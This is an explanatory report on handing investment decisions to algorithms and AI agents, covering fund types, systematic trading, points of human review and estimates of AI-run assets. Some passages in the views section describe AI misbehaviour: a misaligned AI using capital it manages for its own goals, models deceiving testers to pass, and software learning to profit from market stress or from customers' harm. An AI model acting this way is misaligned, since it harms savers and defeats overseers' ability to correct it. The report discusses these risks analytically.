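# Delegating investment decisions to algorithms: hedge funds, AI-managed products and influence over the economy

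## What it means to let an algorithm allocate capital

Capital allocation means deciding which companies, assets or borrowers receive money, and how much. A pension fund allocates capital when it moves savings from bonds into shares, as does a venture investor who backs one start-up over another. Software now makes or shapes many of these decisions, whether it is a small program that restores a portfolio to fixed proportions every month or an AI system that reads the news, picks shares and places the orders. Delegation begins when the software's investment decisions take effect unless a person steps in.

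### The funds and the people whose money they hold

Much of this allocation happens inside funds, which pool money from many investors. An index fund tries to match the return of a market index such as the S&P 500, which follows 500 of the largest US public companies. Nobody at the fund picks shares. *Index Funds*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that many indexes weight each company by its market capitalisation (the share price times the number of shares outstanding). If one company is worth twice as much as another, a fund tracking such an index puts twice as much money into it, so a formula allocates the capital. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose own shares trade on a stock exchange throughout the day, so anyone with a brokerage account can buy one. Most ETFs track an index, though a few hold a single asset such as gold.

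Hedge funds, venture funds and private equity funds are private funds, which may not be offered to the general public. A hedge fund mostly holds things it can sell quickly, such as listed shares. It often borrows to enlarge its positions and may sell short, which means selling shares it does not own in the hope that the price falls. A venture fund buys minority stakes in start-ups. A private equity fund usually buys control of a more mature company, often with borrowed money, and then helps run it. According to the SEC's *Starting a Private Fund* (2024), hedge funds typically do not help run the companies they invest in, except for specialists such as shareholder activists. So an algorithm that picks a hedge fund's shares mostly changes who owns them, while one that picked a private equity fund's targets would help decide who runs a company.

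The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on hedge funds lists pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals as typical investors. According to the SEC's *Private Fund Statistics* for the first quarter of 2025, pension plans supplied about 21% of the net assets of large hedge funds and 23% of those of large private equity funds. Non-profits supplied 14% of the hedge fund money, US individuals 11%, and other private funds a fifth. Through a pension plan, a retired teacher may well have savings in a hedge fund that would never accept her as a client.

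### How a systematic fund turns data into trades

In a discretionary fund, managers choose each investment by judgement. A systematic fund, also called a quantitative or quant fund, trades according to a model or written rules. Alentorn (2026), who works in a systematic team at the asset manager Jupiter, writes in *Systematic investing* that traditional managers read annual reports themselves and meet company executives, while his team analyses public data in bulk by computer.

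*From Deep Learning to LLMs* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as a pipeline that starts with data: prices, company accounts, news and sometimes satellite images or mobile phone signals. The fund cleans the data, fills the gaps and puts everything into one format. It then calculates signals, which are numbers that may carry some information about future prices. A common signal is a share's return over the past six months.

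A model then turns the signals into a forecast for each asset. "Alpha" is the return beyond what a fund's exposure to the market explains, though investors also use the word loosely for the forecast. Forecasting is the least reliable step, because market data are mostly noise. *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (Edén Wallberg and Karolin, 2026) tested standard methods on ETFs over twenty years of public data. It found that forecasts of risk worked surprisingly well, but judged predicting returns futile. Large funds have better data, which they keep secret.

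Portfolio construction converts forecasts into holdings. Edén Wallberg and Karolin summarise it as maximising return minus risk minus cost, subject to trading limits. Risk covers how much each asset's price swings and how far the assets swing together. Cost covers fees and the gap between buying and selling prices.

The last step is placing the orders. A large purchase pushes up the price, so the fund splits it into pieces and spreads them over time. Software can also choose where to send each trade. *Quant hedge fund of the year*, a profile from the Risk Awards 2018, described a learning algorithm at the hedge fund Man AHL that sent each trade to the firm's own execution programs, to outside dealers' programs or to its human traders, and favoured whichever had been getting the best results. Monitoring software runs throughout, and can tighten the limits for the next round if the portfolio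 leans too heavily on one industry.

### A worked example with three stocks

A hypothetical fund has $10 million, which it can hold in stocks A, B and C or in cash. Its signal is each stock's return over the past six months. Its model multiplies that return by one fifth to forecast how much the stock will earn over the coming year above what cash earns. The one fifth is a model parameter, a stored number that sets how the model turns data into a forecast.

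Suppose each stock has a volatility (the typical size of its yearly swings) of 20%, and the three move independently. The fund penalises risk by subtracting 1.25 times the portfolio's variance, which is volatility squared, from its expected return. This example ignores trading costs. If *w* is the share of the fund in stock A, then A adds 0.06*w* of expected return and incurs a risk penalty of 0.05*w*², since 1.25 × 0.20² = 0.05. Expected return minus the penalty is largest at *w* = 0.6. For each of the three stocks, the best weight is ten times its forecast return.

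Two limits apply. No stock may exceed 40% of the fund, and the fund may not sell short.

| Stock | Six-month return | Forecast | Weight before limits | Weight after limits | Weight now | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +30% | +6% | 60% | 40% | 20% | Buy $2.0m |
| B | +15% | +3% | 30% | 30% | 35% | Sell $0.5m |
| C | −5% | −1% | −10% | 0% | 30% | Sell $3.0m |

Cash rises from $1.5 million to $3 million. The money the limit keeps out of A stays in cash because B is already at its best size.

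A month later, the six-month returns are 10% for A, 25% for B and still −5% for C. Assume for simplicity that the holdings have kept their value. The forecasts become 2%, 5% and −1%, and the weights after limits become 20%, 40% and zero, so the program sells $2 million of A and buys $1 million of B. Nobody at the fund held an opinion about company A when the program bought it or when it sold some of it.

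People chose the list of stocks, the signal, the risk penalty and the limits, all of which steer the trades. With a limit of 25%, the first month's purchase of A would have been $0.5 million instead of $2 million. Limits can also improve results. *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* (2024) tested a portfolio optimiser on past data. With no limits on holdings, its Sharpe ratio, the return earned per unit of risk, was 0.19, compared with 0.66 for splitting the money equally. Adding limits on cash and on each holding (at most 10% of the fund bought, 5% sold short) raised the ratio to 1.69 and reduced the worst fall from a peak from 79% to 30%. An optimiser without limits takes its largest positions where the forecasts are most extreme, and extreme forecasts are often errors. These are back-tests, which show how a rule would have done in the past, but the gap is wide.

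### Four degrees of delegation

Software may just carry out rules that people wrote. In the simplest case, a program keeps a portfolio near 60% US shares and 40% bonds by selling some shares and buying bonds at set intervals. Edén Wallberg and Karolin calculate that an investor who bought that mix in 2005 and never touched it would have ended 2025 with 86% in shares, so even this program is allocating capital. Large firms use far more elaborate rules, and Bridgewater, one of the biggest hedge fund managers, became known for them. Acadian's *Our Systematic Edge* describes a method in which investment ideas come from economic intuition, while portfolio construction, implementation and risk management are systematic.

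A learned model goes further, because nobody wrote its rules. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until its forecasts fit past data. The line between written and learned rules is blurred. A researcher could have picked the one fifth in the three-stock fund or estimated it with a regression, and either way a person can read the number and object to it. A person cannot read a deep neural network this way, since it may have millions of parameters. Cao and colleagues count interpretation among the main difficulties of deep learning in investment, along with overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in past data that do not recur. A fund is AI-run if a learned model mainly chooses its holdings, not if it merely buys shares in AI companies.

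An AI agent can take over both the research and the trading. It is a language model (an AI system that is trained on text and can read, reason and write) with tools for actions such as searching, running code or placing orders. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 such agents routinely held and moved real money in public markets. The newer of the two systems it covers ran from June to August 2026 and let users create agents that traded cryptocurrency derivatives. Most of those accounts held $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices, alongside a small pool of real capital.

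Agents that cover the whole investment pipeline are still rare. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, reviewed the research and found that most systems concentrate on finding signals, and that most of the evidence on order execution comes from back-tests, replays of past markets and dry runs. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a design about as complete as any proposed so far. Its agents forecast returns for 18 asset classes, build portfolios by 21 methods, criticise one another's work, vote and combine the results, within limits set by an investment policy statement.

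Handing this much to an agent raises the question of what goals it pursues. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A model that loses money because it forecasts badly is inaccurate rather than misaligned.

AI can also be limited to giving advice. Wallstreetcn's *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*, a Chinese-language article from September 2026, profiles Bracket22, a firm that consists of its founder, Brian Kelly, and four AI agents. One agent develops quantitative strategies, another reads price charts, a third argues against the investment case and the fourth collects the results for Kelly. He trades only his own money and has published no returns. Kelly makes the final decision, so strictly speaking he has not delegated any investment decisions, but the agents still determine most of what he sees. The article also points out that agents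 built on similar models and data can miss the same things.

A firm can delegate to several of these degrees at once, at different steps of its investment process, so the label describes a step more than the company. In RAPTOR, a system described by Hua and colleagues, agents give opinions about assets and a conventional optimiser turns those opinions into portfolio weights. At Man AHL, the learning algorithm decided how to trade, which is a much smaller decision to delegate than what to buy.

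### Where a person can step in

People can enter the process at six points. In the three-stock fund they look like this:

1. Design: someone chooses the data, the stocks the fund may hold and the size of the risk penalty.
2. Approval of the model: someone studies the back-tests and allows the program to trade real money.
3. Risk limits: someone sets the 40% ceiling and decides whether to allow short selling.
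4. Review of single trades: someone looks at the order to sell $3 million of C before it reaches the market, and can refuse it.
5. Override: a manager hears of fraud at company A and sells the holding, whatever the model's forecast.
6. Shutdown: someone stops the program altogether.

Only the fourth is human review in the strict sense, where a person examines a particular decision before it takes effect. It is also the slowest and most expensive, because someone has to check every trade. An override also requires a person's attention, but only once that person has noticed that something is wrong.

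Software enforces risk limits, so a check before each order does not mean that a person has reviewed it. A person chose the limits, perhaps a year earlier. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes the usual set for AI agents: filters that block any order outside a permitted list of assets, above a maximum size or beyond a borrowing ceiling, and circuit breakers that halt trading in an emergency. A human reviewer would be slower than any filter, and *Agentic Trading* treats delay as the main engineering problem, because a check has to catch bad orders without holding up good ones.

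This is why the phrase "a human is involved" is so uninformative. It applies to Kelly, who decides every trade himself, and would apply equally to a pension fund that wrote an investment policy for a team of agents and then left them to carry it out. BNP Paribas Asset Management's *Quant investing in 2026* advises investors to trust a thoroughly tested model and "avoid emotional intervention during periods of market stress", but also gives people "a vital role in interpreting model outputs". The two are consistent, because people build the model, study its output and improve it, but are supposed to leave it alone when markets fall. A client who heard only about the vital role might well assume that someone approves the trades.

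## Five views on handing investment decisions to machines

BNP Paribas Asset Management's advice to leave a tested model alone makes sense only if the model decides better than the people who might interrupt it. Some investors think machines already decide better, or soon will. Others want AI to do the research and people to decide. Regulators and economists worry about what happens when many funds delegate at once, and some AI safety researchers worry about who or what ends up steering the economy. Other people think managing money would give a machine very little power. One person can hold several of these views. Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of Bridgewater, is building an AI investor to beat human ones and has also warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

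### Machines decide better

The older argument for handing investment decisions to machines is about written rules. Bridgewater's founder, Ray Dalio, required whoever made a trade to write down the cause-and-effect reasoning behind it, according to 华尔街见闻's *桥水的“AI改革”*, a Chinese-language article on the firm's research tools. Colleagues could then check the reasoning for mistakes and replace a rule when they learned something new. Investors can also test a written rule, unlike a trader's hunch, on decades of past prices. And a program applies the rule consistently, even during a terrible week.

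Cliff Asness, co-founder of the quant firm AQR, was slow to embrace machine learning. Bloomberg's *AQR’s Asness Says Machine Learning Won’t Replace Stock-Pickers* (2016) reported his doubt that it would replace people in fundamental investing, which means judging a company's worth from its business. He expected it to dominate high-frequency trading, where a firm has huge amounts of data and can repeat the same experiment many times.

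Eight years later Asness had changed his mind about part of his own job. AQR picks shares with models that predict relative performance from characteristics called factors, such as a low price relative to a company's accounts. Asness used to make the final decision on how much weight each factor gets, but AI now helps to set the weights. "It turns out it's annoyingly better than me," he said in a television interview, according to Bloomberg's *AQR’s Cliff Asness Says AI Has Now Taken Over Parts of His Job* (2024). One of his own decisions shows how hard the task is. In late 2019 he said it was time to give more weight to cheap shares, and the strategy slumped again during the pandemic.

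Asness changed his mind because of the amount of data available. He said investors still need economic theory to judge which patterns are plausible when data are scarce, but can sometimes do without it when data are plentiful. So he has not argued for handing every decision to machines, and in a talk published by iConnections, a company that runs investment conferences, he spoke of "partially surrendering to the machines". Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025) reported that machine learning accounted for about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund.

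Jensen wants to go much further. Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* describes the mission of his research lab as building "a fully artificial investor that can outcompete humans". The argument is that the information that moves markets keeps growing while human attention does not, so no person or team can follow all the causes at work. Jensen says on a Bridgewater page that machines "are better at finding patterns across times and across countries". An AI investor might also make different mistakes from those humans make. Nir Bar Dea, Bridgewater's chief executive, said that the firm's AI fund was earning alpha "uncorrelated to what our humans do", according to AI Street's *Bridgewater CEO*. That would make the fund valuable even if it were no better than the humans, because a client who held both would have steadier returns. Bar Dea called its returns comparable to those of the human-led strategies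 but gave no figures.

In September 2026, Jensen said that human intuition still carried more weight and performed better than AI in Bridgewater's main strategy, Pure Alpha, according to 东方财富网's *桥水基金高管：或许要“闹出人命后”人类才会出手遏制AI* (2026). But he said AI had almost caught up, in two and a half years, with a system that Bridgewater had spent decades building, and he thought it might clearly outperform all the firm's human investors combined within a few more. Asness, by contrast, admitted that a model at AQR had already beaten him at one task, his own speciality. Both men run firms that sell funds using these models, so their claims call for some caution, though Asness's admission was unflattering to him.

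The boldest argument for delegation is that specialised agents could in theory replace nearly every function of an asset manager, including the chief executive. Institutional Investor's *Eighteen Months ago, I Wrote About How AI Agents Could Be Used* refers back to this argument, which its writer made in February 2025.

### AI should assist while people decide

Executives from three of the largest hedge fund managers described a more cautious approach at a Bloomberg conference in New York in October 2026. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* summarises their remarks, drawing on a Business Insider report. Some investment teams at Citadel have built AI versions of themselves that do research independently. Yet Citadel encourages its fundamental investors to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, but not to come up with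 the investment thesis. Andrew Janian, the firm's interim chief technology officer, said that strict controls keep its agents inside designated environments. Aaron Linsky, a partner at Bridgewater who helped found its AI team, said that nobody had yet worked out how to keep autonomous agents from exposing the firm to security or operational risks.

Greg Bond, chief investment officer at Man Group, was more worried about "cognitive surrender", in which employees come to depend too much on what the AI produces. He argued that human judgement and critical thinking remain essential, particularly because human behaviour ultimately drives financial markets. His point about human behaviour gets weaker as machines do more of the trading, but there is more reason to worry about dependence, since people who stop forming their own opinions also lose the practice they would need to notice a bad one.

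In this arrangement AI does the laborious part. Man Group's agents reduce company information to a small set of key questions, which cuts the time this analysis takes by 80%, according to FIA, a trade body for the derivatives industry. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes a Man Group system that drafts the rationale for trades, and a Bridgewater system whose dashboards require a portfolio manager to sign off any trade it suggests, a step that counts as human review in the strict sense. Even start-up funds built around many AI tools leave the final investment decision to human managers, Hedgeweek reports, though they need far fewer people to prepare it.

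There are good reasons to keep a person involved in investment decisions. A manager may know that this month's figures mean something different from past ones because a company has just changed its accounting. An agent that can place orders can do damage that one that only assists with research cannot. The traders in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) pointed to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though they had a personal interest in predicting that they would keep their jobs.

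Bond's warning is also awkward for his own side. If a manager approves fifty AI-written recommendations a day and never rejects one, the manager is making the decisions in name only, and the firm has delegated them without saying so. Some firms also don't fit neatly on one side. Bridgewater asks for sign-offs in one system, but it tells investors, in the risk notice on its *AIA Labs* page, that it may use AI tools "directly for investment and asset allocation decisions". In that part of the business, according to an article that Bridgewater quotes on its website, "humans train the machine that determines the rules".

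### Delegation endangers markets and savers

A model that works well for one fund can still be dangerous when many funds use similar ones. Quants call this problem crowding, and Davies (2026) explains it in *The wittiest quant describes how AI is changing his job*. Many quants apply similar mathematics to the same data, so they arrive at similar portfolios. When something goes wrong, they all try to sell at once, there are not enough buyers, and everyone loses more than their models predicted.

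The hypothetical three-stock fund's program sold $3 million of stock C in the first month. If a hundred funds with the same size and holdings had used that program, they would have tried to sell $300 million of C together. The falling price would then have lowered C's six-month return, the signal the program uses, and given other funds following that signal a reason to sell too. Each fund could have tested its program carefully and found nothing wrong, because a back-test normally doesn't account for how a hundred copies of the program would change past prices.

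Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, feared that AI would make this worse by leading many firms to rely on the same underlying model or data supplier. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system for the G20 countries, raised similar concerns in 2024 about correlated trading and dependence on a few suppliers. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has stressed that if AI systems reach the same conclusion within minutes, a crisis that once took days could be over before the authorities meet. In 2025, the Bank of England raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without being instructed to.

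Opacity makes each of these harder to deal with. A supervisor can ask a trader why she sold, but neither the supervisor nor the fund may be able to predict which conditions would make a large neural network sell everything.

Savers face a more direct danger. An investment app can learn which suggestions a customer is likely to follow. If the firm earns more when customers trade more, and its software takes the firm's revenue into account, the software may learn to recommend trades that benefit the firm, while the customer sees only the recommendation. The SEC under Gensler proposed rules against such conflicts of interest in 2023, but the agency dropped them in 2025.

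People herd too, and quants crowded into the same trades before language models existed, so the danger depends on whether the models funds adopt are more alike than the human judgements and older programs they replace. AI may even help to detect crowding. Giuseppe Paleologo, the quant in Davies's article and head of quant research at the hedge fund Balyasny, was using OpenAI's models to work on this problem.

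### Delegated capital could carry AI influence over the economy

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to run them, and that this pressure weakens as AI takes over the work and the decisions, even if no AI plots to bring that about. On this view, handing investment decisions to machines would be a problem even if markets stayed calm and savers got decent returns.

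Investment fits the argument quite well, because a company that wants capital has to persuade someone to provide it. If models make most investment decisions, companies have a reason to change themselves to meet the models' criteria, whether or not any human investor would have wanted that. Each fund delegates because its rivals did and earned more, so models gain influence by drift, without anyone choosing the overall result.

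Influence by design would need a misaligned AI that deliberately used the money it managed to pursue its own goals. It might favour companies that were useful to it, or use the votes that come with their shares. Jensen takes the general danger seriously. *Chief Of World's Largest Hedge Fund Says AI Could Kill People* (McIntyre, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the rest follows logically" for anyone who thinks people can build something smarter than themselves with goals of its own. He was speaking on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, according to Gestión's *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA* (2026). 东方财富网 reports that he also pointed to the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an early sign of how AI could get out of control, and said that models may deceive their testers to pass.

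Jensen was warning about AI in general, not about portfolios. His warning would extend to control of the economy through capital only if an AI directed a lot of money, its decisions changed what companies do, and the people responsible either missed what was happening or couldn't stop it.

### Capital is a weak or well-guarded lever

David Booth, founder of the asset manager Dimensional Fund Advisors, gives a reason to doubt those steps, although he is writing about whether AI can pick winning shares. *AI may change the world. It just won’t change how you invest* (Booth, 2026) describes the stock market as an information-processing machine that works faster than any human or model. To beat it, an AI agent would have to know which shares are mispriced and when. If AI does make information easier to gather, every participant benefits, so no single model should stay ahead for long.

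The same competition would make it expensive to misuse capital. If an AI fund paid $120 for shares worth $100 to support the company, other investors would readily sell to it. When the price returned to $100, the fund would have lost a sixth of what it spent and would have less money for the next attempt. Its clients can see the losses and withdraw what remains. The manager also owes them a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty in the client's interest, which is a strong reason to switch off a model that wastes their money.

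Bridgewater starts from the same premise as Booth. It calls markets "the first superintelligence that humans created" and tries to beat them, while Booth concludes that investors should buy a broad portfolio and stop guessing. He too sells funds that suit his conclusion. His argument still leaves room for machines to do a great deal, because prices absorb information only when somebody trades on it, and an AI could do that trading.

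The safeguards also have gaps. A fund can have influence without beating the market, as an index fund can by holding large stakes in companies and voting those shares. Rivals cannot sell short a start-up whose shares do not trade, and investors in venture and private equity funds usually commit their money for years. A model that earned ordinary returns while slightly favouring certain companies would be a hard case for this view, because competitors would have little to exploit and clients would have little reason to leave.

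### The questions that divide them

1. **How much is delegated?** The fears about herding and influence matter in proportion to the money involved. The size of a firm is a poor guide to this: AQR managed $128 billion in April 2025, but learned models supplied only part of the signals even in its flagship multi-strategy fund.
2. **Is human control real?** Citadel and Man Group rely on people to exercise judgement. If those people rarely disagree with the software, their funds are closer to full delegation than they appear.
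3. **Do the machines invest well enough for delegation to grow?** Jensen expects AI to overtake Bridgewater's investors within years, while Booth expects no model to stay ahead. If Booth is right, clients have less reason to move their money to AI-run funds.
4. **Do the decisions reach companies?** Delegation matters more to a company when it extends to funding start-ups, buying control or voting at annual meetings, because those decisions can change what the company does.
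5. **Who is answerable?** The law protects savers only if a client or regulator can hold someone responsible for a model's decision, including one that nobody at the firm can explain.
6. **Does capital confer power?** Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect influence to build up without anyone intending it. Against that stand competition, withdrawals and the law, and the disagreement is over whether they would work against an AI that was patient and did not lose money.

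## How much money is invested with little human review

Nearly all the money that software can be shown to invest follows rules that people wrote. Index funds in the United States held $21.88 trillion at the end of June 2026, according to *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026), a monthly count by the Investment Company Institute, the trade body for US funds. Hedge funds of every kind, including discretionary ones, managed $5.64 trillion at the end of September, according to data from the firm HFR reported in Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund assets edge to record $5.64tn* (2026). EU funds in which AI was the main driver of investment decisions held about €0.65 billion in early 2024, based on figures in *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), a study by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator.

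| Layer | Amount | Date | Source | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index funds (US) | $21.88tn | June 2026 | ICI | Software carries out published rules |
| Systematic hedge funds | Very roughly $280bn–$440bn in trend-following funds; no total for the others | September 2026 | Estimated from the HFR figures in Hedgeweek | Written rules, learned models or both |
| Robo-advised accounts | No comparable count | – | – | Written rules, often applied to index funds |
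| AI-run funds (EU) | About €0.65bn | Early 2024 | Calculated from ESMA | A learned model mainly chooses the holdings |
| Funds steered by language models (EU) | None identified; one fund mentioned generative AI, as an aid to choosing shares | Early 2024 | ESMA | AI advises |

A robo-adviser is a service that automatically builds and rebalances a saver's portfolio based on a questionnaire. The table gives no amount for robo-advisers because fund statistics count funds, and robo-advisers mostly invest their clients' money in funds that other companies run.

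### Index funds follow a rule, not an AI

Index funds follow formulas that index providers publish. When a company joins the S&P 500, anyone can use a spreadsheet to estimate how much of its stock the tracking funds will have to buy. The funds make no forecasts, so there is nothing for a model to learn. People make the remaining judgements. For example, a committee decides which companies enter the S&P 500, and savers choose that index over another.

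An index fund is an extreme case of delegation in that hardly anyone reviews its individual purchases, but a very mild one in that everyone knows in advance what they will be. ESMA's study supports treating index funds separately from AI-managed funds, since only two of the 145 EU funds that said they used AI to invest tracked an index.

Index funds are also still growing. According to ICI's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book*, they held 19% of the assets in long-term US funds (all except money market funds) at the end of 2010. By June 2026 they held 53.7%. Their share was 63.8% among funds that invest in US stocks and 38.2% among bond funds. That month, investors put a net $119 billion into index funds and took $8 billion out of active ones.

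These figures cover only the United States. Regulated funds worldwide held $88.0 trillion at the end of 2025, according to ICI. The US share of world fund assets is 51.5%, according to the *International Statistical Release (Q4 2025)* from EFAMA, the European fund industry's trade body.

### Which hedge funds are systematic

HFR sorts hedge funds into four groups by what they trade, so a fund's group gives little indication of whether a person or a program makes its decisions. Equity hedge funds ($1.72 trillion in the third quarter of 2026) buy some shares and sell others short. Event-driven funds ($1.57 trillion) bet on mergers, stock market listings and companies in distress. Relative value funds ($1.45 trillion) bet on price gaps between related securities. Macro funds ($897 billion) bet on whole economies through currencies, interest rates and commodities.

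Trend following is a plainly systematic strategy within macro. Funds that use it buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, much as the three-stock fund did with its six-month returns. HFR's *Hedge Fund Industry Asset Growth Shatters Records* (2026) refers to "quantitative, trend-following CTA strategies" and tracks them with the Systematic Diversified index. CTA stands for commodity trading advisor, a US legal term for managers who trade futures.

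HFR's public summaries report the growth in trend-following assets but not the total, which can be roughly estimated from that growth. Assets rose by $23.5 billion in the third quarter, while the matching index returned 5.7%. If returns produced the whole increase, the funds began the quarter with about $410 billion. If the funds instead took in all $8.8 billion of the new money that went to macro funds, returns produced only $14.7 billion, and the funds began with about $260 billion. Adding the $23.5 billion increase to each figure gives the range in the table. The estimate could easily be far off, because the index may not reflect the largest funds' returns and clients may have moved money between macro strategies.

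The other quant funds are spread across HFR's groups. With Intelligence's *Billion Dollar Club* (2026), a ranking of large hedge fund managers, lists four successful AQR strategies from 2025. One trades shares with little exposure to the market, one combines several strategies, one follows trends, and one buys and shorts shares. They would fall into three of HFR's four groups, even though one quant firm runs them all. AQR added more than $50 billion in 2025 and overtook Bridgewater as the largest hedge fund manager. The two largest firms in the ranking are therefore both known for systematic investing. Quant-focused funds grew by 30% on average that year, more than any other strategy for which With Intelligence gives a figure.

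Systematic hedge funds therefore hold at least a few hundred billion dollars and at most $5.64 trillion, the total for the whole hedge fund industry. The published categories don't allow a much narrower estimate.

### Why the layers do not add up to a total

Estimates differ even on the size of the whole hedge fund industry. At the end of 2025 it was $4.6 trillion according to With Intelligence and $5.99 trillion according to ION Analytics' *Hedge Fund Industry Assets Under Management*. HFR's *Investor Inflows Drive Global Hedge Fund Industry Capital to New Record* (2026) gives $5.22 trillion for March 2026, after growth of $64 billion that quarter, which implies about $5.16 trillion at the end of 2025.

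Much of the gap comes from differing definitions of a hedge fund. ION Analytics includes $799 billion in funds that only buy shares and never sell short, and $773 billion in balanced funds, which hold a mix of shares and bonds. Many people wouldn't call either a hedge fund. Without them, its estimate falls from the highest of the three to the lowest, at $4.4 trillion.

The strategy labels are even less comparable. In the first quarter of 2026, macro funds held $180 billion by ION Analytics' count and $821 billion by HFR's. ION Analytics puts funds it classes as algorithmic in a category called "Other", along with mutual funds, closed-end funds and other types. The whole category held $99 billion. AQR's hedge funds alone probably held about that much, since adding more than $50 billion nearly doubled their assets. The "algorithmic" label therefore leaves out most systematic investing.

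Official figures can be far larger because they count borrowed money. Walker (2026), in *Hedge fund portfolio liquidity hits record $13.8 trillion*, reported on data from the US Office of Financial Research, a government body that monitors financial risks. The $13.8 trillion is almost two and a half times HFR's total for the industry. Suppose clients give a fund $100 million and it borrows another $200 million to buy bonds. HFR would count only the clients' $100 million, while a regulator adding up the fund's assets would count $300 million. The smaller number better shows how much of people's savings depends on a model. The larger one matters more for the danger that many funds sell at once, because a fund may also have to sell the bonds it bought with borrowed money.

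The layers also overlap. If a saver gives $10,000 to a robo-adviser that buys an index ETF, the money would appear in both rows, as $20,000 in total. Pension funds and hedge funds also buy ETFs. In its 2025 survey, S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500, counted $19.8 trillion tied to its indices, but adding that to ICI's $21.88 trillion would count many of the same funds twice. About $5.2 trillion of the S&P total was the face value of futures and other exchange-traded contracts, which is much more than the cash investors had put down to hold them.

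### What ESMA found in 44,000 funds

ESMA's study is the most careful attempt to measure AI-run investing. ESMA searched 825,000 prospectuses, information sheets and marketing documents from 44,000 EU funds for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in 22 languages. It then checked several thousand documents by hand to separate funds that used AI to invest from funds that only bought shares in AI companies.

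In one count, 145 funds said they used AI, about one in 300. Half were equity funds, and 133 were open to ordinary savers. The number on the market at any one time doubled from 57 at the start of 2020 to 115 in mid-2023, then fell to 106 by early 2024. Together the funds held just over €13 billion. Most of that was in UCITS, the main class of EU retail funds, where it made up about 0.1% of assets.

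A fund can say it uses AI even if AI plays only a small part in its decisions, so the researchers also judged whether AI was the main driver of each fund's decisions. They counted a fund that relied primarily on a deep-learning model to score stocks, but not one whose manager used machine learning "to help identify stocks". ESMA acknowledges that such judgements are partly subjective. AI was the main driver in only about 30% of the funds, and those funds held 5% of the money.

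Five per cent of €13 billion is €0.65 billion, or about €6 in every €100,000 held by UCITS. That averages €15 million to €20 million per fund, which is very small for an investment fund. Even among the funds with AI in their names, AI primarily determined the strategy in only about half.

ESMA found no clear difference in performance between these funds and others. Over three years to mid-2024, equity funds that used AI returned an average of 1.11% a quarter and other equity funds 0.70%, but chance could easily explain the difference. Their alphas were almost identical, at −0.37% and −0.35% a quarter. But the alpha comparison included only 35 AI equity funds, and its margin of error allows for the group to have an advantage of up to about 0.8 percentage points a year or a disadvantage of up to about 0.9. Either would matter a great deal to a saver over twenty years.

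The study may also have missed much of the AI that funds use. It relied on what funds choose to tell investors, and ESMA thinks managers mostly leave out tools that help with research but don't directly set the portfolio. The sample included few alternative investment funds, the EU category that includes hedge funds. Bridgewater's multibillion-dollar AI fund, which was outside the study's scope, has more assets than all the AI-driven funds ESMA found combined. The asset figures stop in early 2024, before most of the recent progress in language models.

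*Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability* (Leung, Wong and Lu, 2025), written for the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's research department, found that 4,827 of 87,090 equity funds, or 5.5%, used AI in investment decisions, compared with 0.3% in ESMA's study. The higher figure came from a broader search, which included terms such as "decision tree", "cluster analysis" and "text mining" that quants were using long before the current boom. The researchers then used ChatGPT to review the 16,529 prospectuses that contained at least one of the terms, and Claude to check ChatGPT's answers.

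Leung and colleagues' wider definition seems to explain much of the gap between the two results, though the samples differ too. They counted any use of AI in investment decisions and caution that people may still have taken part in those decisions, so their figure is more comparable to ESMA's 145 funds than to the 30% of those funds that AI mainly drove. They also counted funds rather than money. A study by Praxmarer and Simon, which ESMA cites, found that 103 of 44,582 US mutual funds declared using AI, a rate close to ESMA's.

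### What firms say they use AI for

Surveys can find uses of AI that never appear in a prospectus. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets*, a presentation from March 2026, covers a survey of more than 700 firms that ESMA and national regulators carried out in the third quarter of 2025. The firms reported 836 uses of AI, about half of them still in development. Most of the 836 were office work such as drafting, summarising, processing data and writing code.

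Of the 836 uses, 19 were for portfolio optimisation, 10 for algorithmic trading, three for high-frequency trading and two for robo-advice, so only about 4% involved choosing or trading investments. Another 20 helped to manage portfolio risk. ESMA classed 5% of all uses, or roughly 40, as highly autonomous, with a human "out of the loop". Some of those may have been chatbots or identity checks rather than systems that moved money.

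A count of uses doesn't measure how much money is involved. One portfolio optimiser at a giant manager could steer more money than the other 18 combined. The sample is also lopsided. Portugal and Malta supplied 44% of the responses, while only five firms responded from Luxembourg, Europe's largest fund centre. A third of the respondents had ten employees or fewer, and small firms used AI much less than large ones. The survey is good evidence that AI rarely makes investment decisions at a typical European firm, but weaker evidence about the share of money that AI invests.

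The Dutch regulator AFM surveyed 323 firms in the first half of 2025 for *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) and found that 53% used AI or planned to within a year. Fund managers mostly used it to gather information and analyse data. By contrast, among proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money) using AI, 65% used it to tune the parameters of their trading algorithms and 62% to forecast prices.

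Tuning of this kind is hard to place in the table because the line between written and learned rules is blurred. Proprietary traders also have no clients, so the money they trade doesn't appear in any count of assets under management. As a result, the Dutch firms most willing to use AI in their trading are missing from all five rows of the table.

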